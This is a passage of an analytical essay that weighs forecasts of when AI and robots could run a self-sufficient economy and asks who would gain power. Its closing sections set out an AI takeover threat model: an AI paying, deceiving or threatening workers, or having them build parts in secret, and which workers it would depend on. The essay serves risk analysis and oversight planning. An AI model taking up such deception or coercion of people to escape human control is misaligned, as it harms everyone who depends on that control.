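| Robots that cope with changes in their surroundings | Cotra | Demonstrations exist, but few published failure rates |
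| Machines doing a growing share of the work in chip plants and power stations | Cotra | Nobody has mapped the whole chain |
| More humanoids | Both | Over 38,000 shipped in nine months, mostly for research, entertainment and data collection |
| Cheaper robots that are easier to repair | Lee | Prices are falling, but makers publish little about repairs |

Cotra would push her date back if general-purpose robotics stagnated after Google DeepMind's advances of 2025. She would count any kind of automation as progress, including machines built for a single task, so a chip plant full of specialised robots would move her estimate much more than Lee's. Lee's estimate depends more on humanoids. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role beside the machines. If humanoids could replace a growing share of workers, he thinks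 that share might reach 100 percent after a decade or so.

### A million robots a month

The best-known early date comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI becomes far more intelligent than any person around the end of 2027. During 2028, the United States and China waive regulations in special economic zones, where AI directs human workers through phones and smart glasses. By the end of that year, the zones make a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, but it grows faster by buying from the ordinary economy. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone and keeps expanding, which implies that it is self-sufficient by then.

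Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. He and his co-authors looked at how quickly American industry converted to war production in the 1940s, then guessed that a million superintelligent managers could carry out a similar conversion about five times faster.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that guess. Denain and Rivière assumed that makers would produce 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. The scenario's million robots a month is 12 million a year, so output would have to grow sixtyfold in twelve months. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year in the Second World War. At that pace, sixtyfold growth would take about four years (2.8⁴ ≈ 61). The comparison is imperfect because the scenario includes many kinds of robots, and simple ones are easier to make.

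Kokotajlo defended the speed-up in an 80,000 Hours interview. He argued that if Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, human performance has not reached a natural limit, and a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that lobbying, regulation and slow adoption would get in the way. Kokotajlo agreed that they would slow the build-up enormously and said this was why it took a whole year. He added that wartime industry had also faced bottlenecks and had overcome them.

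This reply works for delays that better management can remove, but it is weaker for physical steps. Tesla's Shanghai plant, one of the fastest recent projects, took almost six months to build. Output in the scenario would have to double about every two months, so builders would need to work several times faster than in the best recent examples.

Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science-fiction writer, makes a broader version of this objection in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. He argues that such scenarios treat the physical world like a computer that a clever hacker can take over, when moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. How much this matters depends on the growth rate. A month at sea is a serious delay for an industry that doubles every two months, but a small one if it doubles every year.

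The scenario uses Tesla's Shanghai car factory as its reference point for later growth. The factory weighs an estimated 600,000 tons, based on its floor area and the weight of the Empire State Building, and produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, more than twice its own weight. But the calculation omits the steel mills, chip plants and mines that supply the factory. Binder's figures for whole industries include such suppliers and also give a doubling time of about a year, so they support the scenario's growth rate better than the car factory does.

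### Forecasts of capable AI

Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo has revised his dates several times and has also changed which events he forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Median of 2028 |
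| Later interview | AGI | Median of 2029 |
| April 2026 | A leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Median of mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | Likely in 2027 |

In the interview, he put 80 to 90 percent of his probability on the next ten years or so, and the rest on much later dates. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change to programming having progressed faster than he and his colleagues had expected. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median for the same event from early 2032 to mid-2030.

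The larger change came in November. METR, the evaluation organisation where Cotra works, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4 percent. They now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

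None of these estimates gives a date for robots that can do all physical work. If the interval in *AI 2027* still held, superintelligence in 2027 would lead to a self-sufficient machine economy by about 2030. That interval depends on the guess that AI can speed up a wartime conversion fivefold, and faster AI research does not test that guess.

A forecaster can expect very capable AI soon and full automation much later. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. He also predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

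### What prediction websites say about robots

Metaculus forecasters give a 74 percent chance, up from an earlier 45 percent, that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for less than $20,000 before 2030. The question does not require the robot to be reliable.

Other forecasting questions are even less relevant to self-sufficiency. In November 2024 the median forecast on Metaculus was that makers would sell 4.7 million humanoids for housework before 2031, with the middle half of forecasts between 1.6 and 11.3 million. The median later fell to about 3.5 million. On Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots*, forecasters once gave Tesla a 10 percent chance of making 1,000 identical humanoids that work without human control before 2028. Tesla has since begun production but has not published its output. Metaculus' *When will a humanoid robot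 be created* (2023) has a median of 2050, but it is about robots that the public cannot tell from people, and a robot would not need to look human to repair a power station.

The most relevant of the Metaculus forecasts is that robots will build a small house on their own in August 2032. Construction takes varied physical work, but people could still make the robots, supply the materials and fix the machines. It would be more useful to forecast when a chip plant, a mine or a power station will first run for a year with nobody operating or repairing it.

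### Multiplying ten probabilities

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is much more sceptical. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They estimated a less than 1% chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour and would be doing it on a large scale. That milestone differs from self-sufficiency, which has no price limit but allows no human help.

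They listed ten things that had to happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
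| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The robot estimate starts from a budget of $10 an hour for the body. A robot that lasts 20,000 hours could then cost $200,000. If AI did a tenth of the world's work and most of that work needed robots, manufacturers would have to make about 40 million robots a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered chip needs ranging from hundreds of thousands of wafers to a billion, because nobody knew how much computing such AI would require. They also pointed to the chip shortage that began in 2020. Chipmakers needed about three years to catch up, even though cars mostly use older chips and carmakers lost an estimated $210 billion in revenue in 2021 alone.

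Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one really assumes that all the earlier conditions hold. Suppose two events each have a 50 percent chance, but the second has a 90 percent chance once the first has happened. The chance of both is 45 percent, while multiplying the two 50 percent figures gives 25 percent. Small errors like this add up over ten steps. Ten steps at 90 percent each give only a 35 percent chance that all of them happen.

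Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They assumed that a world close to such AI would build chip plants and power stations much faster than today's and face a higher risk of war and regulation. Their figures do not show how the probabilities of the steps depend on when capable AI arrives. Companies would have fifteen years to build robots and chip plants before 2043 if it arrives in 2028, but only three if it arrives in 2040. An early arrival therefore raises the probability of several later steps at once and leaves less time for a war or depression to derail the first ones.

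Progress since 2023 has undermined the software estimates. Even if the first three conditions are now certain, which is an optimistic assumption, the probabilities of the other seven multiply to about 10 percent. If the extra time raised the robot estimate to 80 percent and the chip estimate to 70 percent, the product would be 21 percent. Most of the original pessimism came from software and computing costs, but on these numbers the physical and political steps still make the event unlikely.

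UBTech sells its full-size humanoids for about $95,000, well within the $200,000 budget, but nobody has shown that such robots last 20,000 hours or can do most jobs. If makers ship about 54,000 humanoids in 2026 and output doubles every year, it will reach 40 million a year around 2036.

Production of chipmaking equipment has grown far more slowly. ASML expected to ship 55 extreme ultraviolet machines in 2022 and can build about 65 in 2026. The number of AI chips could still multiply because, by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate, NVIDIA's data-centre chips took up only about 0.5 percent of the most advanced wafers in 2023. Factories could switch capacity from phone and laptop chips to AI chips, but only until AI chips take up most of it.

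### A worked timeline

A simple timeline starts at the date when AI matches top experts at cognitive work and adds three delays: the time until robots can do most physical work, the time to build enough robots, and the time to automate the last human tasks. The inputs below are illustrative and partly based on the forecasts above.

| Term | Fast case | Slow case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI | Start of 2028 | Start of 2035 | 7 years |
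| Robot ability | 1 year | 15 years | 14 years |
| Build-up | 4 years | 15 years | 11 years |
| Last human tasks | 2 years | 10 years | 8 years |
| **Self-sufficient AI** | **2035** | **2075** | **40 years** |

The fast case assumes that Lifland and colleagues are roughly right about AI, and that Kokotajlo is right that AI would quickly learn to control robots. Four years of wartime-style growth would produce about 17 million humanoids. Working around the clock at human speed, they could replace about 68 million full-time workers. That would be enough if, as Cotra guesses, AI now depends on tens of millions of people. The robots would take over existing mines, power stations and chip plants, so the economy would not have to double first.

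The slow case assumes that robots need better hands and more durable bodies, and that scaling them up takes 15 years, the middle of Lee's range. The results are close to Cotra's and Lee's dates, but some of the inputs come from their work, so the agreement doesn't confirm either forecast.

The date depends most on when capable robots arrive. With the fast case otherwise unchanged, a 15-year wait for capable robots would push the date from 2035 to 2049, while a seven-year delay in capable AI would push it only to 2042. Evidence about robot hands and breakdowns would therefore matter much more than the AI Futures Project's recent revisions, which moved its forecast for capable AI by a year or two.

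The last term could be much longer than the table allows. Suppose the hardware layer employs 40 million people today and robots take over 95 percent of the work, leaving two million people. Getting down to about 2,000 would take ten halvings. The fast case requires a halving every two and a half months, and the slow case requires one every year. If the number instead fell by 4.2 percent a year, the rate Jones and Tonetti found for makers of computers and electronics, ten halvings would take more than 160 years. The last 2,000 people would still have to be replaced after that. Fast progress on this term requires AI that can work out unfamiliar repairs, as Cotra expects, because training robots separately for every rare task would take too long.

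AI hardware reaches the weaker milestone, running with two million people instead of 40 million, before the last term begins. This happens in 2033 in the fast case and 2065 in the slow one.

Adding the terms also assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one ends. If manufacturers started to scale up five years before robots were fully capable, and the early robots could be upgraded, the slow case would end in 2070. A deliberate pause in AI development would delay either date, possibly by the full length of the pause.

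The four delays are also likely to be short or long together, because robot control, factory construction and the last repairs would all take longer if AI were poor at learning from experience. Dates near either end of the range are therefore more likely than they would be if the delays were independent.

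## Who would gain power if production no longer needed workers?

If machines could do all production work, workers and ordinary citizens would probably lose power to the people who owned or commanded the machines. It is less certain that one country or company could then dominate all the others. That would depend on how much of the supply chain it controlled and how quickly its rivals could copy it.

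### Why rulers and firms need people

Governments need people to run the economy, pay taxes and serve in the army and police. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that this need may do more than elections to keep states responsive to their citizens. People can refuse to cooperate, and no government can force everyone at once. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

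The need for skilled people may also have helped democracy spread. *Gradual Disempowerment* credits investment in education and the rule of law with helping South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after two generations. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* makes a similar point about the Industrial Revolution, when countries needed educated citizens to use new technology. But the Soviet Union also educated its workers and remained a dictatorship for about seventy years, so the need for skilled people gives them some influence but doesn't guarantee democracy.

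With automated production, a government could tax the owners of machines instead of workers. It could also use AI to watch the population and robots to police it. Tom Davidson argues that advanced AI would help tiny groups seize power mainly because they would no longer need other people's cooperation.

Workers would not all lose their bargaining power at the same time. If machines did 95 percent of the work in a factory but still needed people for the rest, the few remaining workers could stop production by striking, so each would have more power than before. But a strike would achieve little if thousands of laid-off workers could learn the job in a week. People with rare skills, such as those who service lithography machines, would keep their bargaining power longest.

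### The comparison with oil states

Binder points out that rulers who get their income from oil can already ignore their people, and often do. He warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". The political scientist Michael Ross, quoted in Resonans' *How Democracy Slips on Oil*, explains that governments with oil revenue tax their citizens less, and that citizens who pay less tax demand less accountability.

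Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over time instead of comparing oil states with other states. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they found no general tendency for oil to block democracy. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that this finding might hold before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They argue that foreign companies took most of the oil profits until governments in developing countries gained control of those profits in the 1970s.

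*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* covers the opposite case, in which countries run out of oil. It finds that democracy scores rose by about nine percentage points relative to the trend in the 15 years after production peaked, mostly in countries that peaked after 1980. This supports Andersen and Ross. The average effect is large, but not nearly enough to turn a typical dictatorship into a democracy.

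Some oil states have stayed democratic. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how it used existing state institutions to bring the new wealth under political control. Timor-Leste became a democracy despite depending heavily on oil. In Guyana, the ruling party refused to hand over power after an election, but *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) dates this crisis to 2018–2020, before oil production had fully begun, and treats party politics as more important there than oil.

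These cases suggest that strong institutions can protect a democracy whose government no longer depends mainly on taxing workers. However, automation would reduce a government's need for people more than oil does. Norway still needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and even the richest oil monarchy needs people to staff its police. But a government can seize a few oil fields more easily than it can seize robots and factories with many owners. Voters could also spread ownership more widely while they still had influence.

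*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to start taxing AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It wrongly lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Both governments have used oil money to give their citizens a comfortable living while allowing them little say in government. A tax on AI could have the same result if citizens did not control how the revenue was spent.

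### How much is a head start worth?

If two economies start at the same size and grow at the same steady rate, the one that starts earlier is larger by a factor of:

2^(head start/doubling time)

In Binder's example, output doubles every year, so a two-year head start gives four times the output. If output doubled every five years, the same head start would give about 1.3 times. The last row of the table is close to today's growth rate.

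| Doubling time | Six-month head start | Two-year head start | Five-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 5 years | 1.07 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 23 years | 1.02 times | 1.06 times | 1.16 times |

The leader would take time to gain this advantage, because the build-up from today's economy would be slower. Binder expects electricity output, for example, to take about four years to double and another two to double again. At those rates, a country with a two-year head start would have roughly 1.4 times its rival's electricity after its own first doubling and twice as much after its second. Starting size also matters, since a country with a quarter of its rival's industry would need the full fourfold gain to draw level.

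Binder argues that military power still depends on industrial capacity, and that a small country with automated industry could have more firepower than a much more populous one without it. The notes to Forethought's podcast episode with Davidson and Will MacAskill suggest that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Nuclear weapons weaken this argument, because a country with a quarter of the leader's output could still destroy the leader's cities unless the leader could stop its missiles.

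### Could one country outgrow the rest?

If all countries grow at the same constant rate, their shares of world output never change. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers what would happen if growth sped up as an economy got larger. His formula is:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size and *k* sets how strongly size affects growth. Suppose one economy has 60 percent of world output and initially grows by 6 percent a year, while the other has 40 percent and initially grows by 4 percent. The larger economy's share rises to 69 percent after 10 years, 86 percent after 15 and 93 percent after 16. Soon afterwards the formula gives it infinite output, so the formula must fail before then. The larger economy would pull far ahead only if growth kept accelerating for long enough before resources ran short.

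One objection Davidson considers is that countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. A country with a quarter of world output, like the United States today, therefore could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded freely among themselves. It would need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise the American share that far, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

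No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce output. Davidson imagines that every country's output might fall to a third. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, so a country might accept the loss in return for lasting dominance. But the losses would probably be unequal. A country that lost access to Dutch lithography machines could not overcome the shortage through growth until it had learned to make the machines itself.

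Davidson finds most convincing the objection that rivals could copy the leader by hacking it, spying on it, or buying its robots and taking them apart. He also expects American AI companies to earn the most by selling their services to places that already have workers and factories. If an American AI taught German workers to build better robots in German factories, many of the new machines would be in Germany from the start. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales.

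A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks and spying would decline once only AI systems knew the important secrets. The commenter thought even a small nation could win with a large enough head start, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. But secrecy would not protect products the leader had already sold.

Davidson deliberately leaves out military responses, which could matter more than any of these objections. A rival that expects to fall behind by a factor of four has a reason to act while the gap is still small. Mines, power lines and chip plants are large, fixed targets, and a saboteur can stop a chip plant without being able to build one. The slow first doubling would give rivals several years to threaten, sabotage or negotiate. Davidson's analysis therefore gives more support to the claim that one country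 could outgrow the others economically than to the claim that the others would let it.

### Would authoritarian states have an advantage?

Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could build industry faster than other countries even if they lose the race to advanced AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives two reasons to expect authoritarian states to have an advantage in building industry. Their governments can make people consume less and reinvest more, and they may be more willing to ignore environmental rules.

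A country that reinvests more of its output could overtake one that started earlier. By Binder's estimates, an economy that reinvests everything doubles about once a year, while one that reinvests half doubles every 20 months. Suppose a democracy reinvests half and starts two years before an otherwise equal dictatorship that reinvests everything. The democracy is 2.3 times as large when the dictatorship starts, but the dictatorship catches up three years later.

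The dictatorship's advantage in this example is plausible but depends on policy. The example assumes that the dictatorship has equally good AI and chips, and export controls could deny it both. It also assumes that the dictatorship invests well. Governments that suppress criticism can waste money on useless factories for years, although AI planning might reduce such mistakes. Democracies can also reinvest heavily when voters fear a rival, as the United States did during the Second World War, and this could remove much of the dictatorship's advantage.

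### Growth through software or through industry

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that power would be spread more widely if AI progress depended on the whole industrial base than if it depended on software alone. The table shows who would control each kind of progress.

| What drives AI progress | Who would control it | Likely concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
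| AI improves its own software | Owners of existing chips and algorithms, mostly in the United States | Possibly one country or company |
| AI also designs better chips | The same owners, but they would depend on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Less concentrated |
| AI and robots also build chip plants, mines and power stations | Many industries and countries, probably including China and the Gulf states | Widely spread |

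Speed is one reason for the difference. Training a new AI system takes about three months, so a company that improved its software fastest could pull ahead before others reacted. Building a new chip plant takes years, which gives competitors time to catch up and suppliers time to bargain. ASML, for example, could refuse to sell its chipmaking machines.

This advantage could disappear if one company first gained a large lead in software, because it could then enter the industrial stage with better robots and plans than anyone else. Davidson considers a company that starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals match its AI. To own more than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, it would have to double its capital every month. If its capital doubled yearly, it would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. A company could therefore dominate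 AI quickly, but it would probably need new technology or a much longer lead to dominate industry.

Spreading ownership across more countries and companies would not necessarily help workers. A hundred firms in twenty countries might own the automated mines and factories without employing anyone. The firms could check each other's power, but citizens could no longer withhold their labour. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, which would at least leave several elected governments with some control.

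### What a hostile AI would still need

Physical production also matters if AI systems themselves try to take power. Cotra points out that an AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy itself. This protects people only from an AI that cares about its survival and judges its abilities correctly. Cotra expects a period when nobody will be sure whether AI could replace the few remaining workers, and an AI could misjudge this too.

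An AI would need much less to seize power than to become self-sufficient, because it could pay, deceive or threaten people into doing the work. Cotra notes that it might even become self-sufficient by getting people to build what it needs in secret. In the first stage of the industrial explosion that Forethought describes, AI would already be directing workers through cameras and earpieces, and the workers might not know what the parts they were making were for.

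The more workers this required, the harder it would be. At $30,000 a year each, 40 million workers would cost $1.2 trillion, two million would cost $60 billion, and 2,000 would cost $60 million. Controlling tens of millions of people would probably require the cooperation of governments and large companies. A few thousand could be volunteers or coerced helpers, as Cotra has warned.

People might keep the machines running even if the AI neither paid nor threatened them. A power station supplies homes and hospitals as well as data centres, so a crew that shut it down would hurt their own families. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how people could lose control without any seizure of power, through many small decisions that each save time or money. Companies and armies would eventually be unable to remove AI without collapsing or falling behind their rivals. Workers could then stop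 the machines in theory, but would have little practical power to do so.

### Measuring how much AI still needs people

Evaluators could track this dependence at each stage of the supply chain, from mines to data centres. A single total would be misleading, because 500 specialists who need five years of training may be harder to replace than 100,000 drivers who need a month. Four measurements would give a better picture:

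| Question | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| How many people does the stage need? | Hours of human work per unit of output, including contractors and remote staff |
| How rare are their skills? | Training time, and the number of qualified people who work elsewhere |
| Could AI guide a replacement? | Success rates of novices who do the job with AI instructions, compared with experienced staff |
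| How long could AI manage without them? | Output during strikes and planned absences, plus stocks of fuel, parts and finished chips |

The last measurement matters because an AI would need different people over different periods. Most processors would keep working for several years, so an AI could survive for a while without chip engineers, but it might lose electricity within days if grid workers stopped work. An AI that tried to seize power this year would therefore need grid workers far more than chip engineers, but one that had to last for decades would need both.

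Companies already have much of this information in their staffing and maintenance records, and regulators could require them to report it. Novice trials would need more care, since an easy test would make workers look more replaceable than they are. A detailed map would help anyone who wanted to bribe or threaten the most important workers, so evaluators could publish totals for each stage and keep names and sites confidential.
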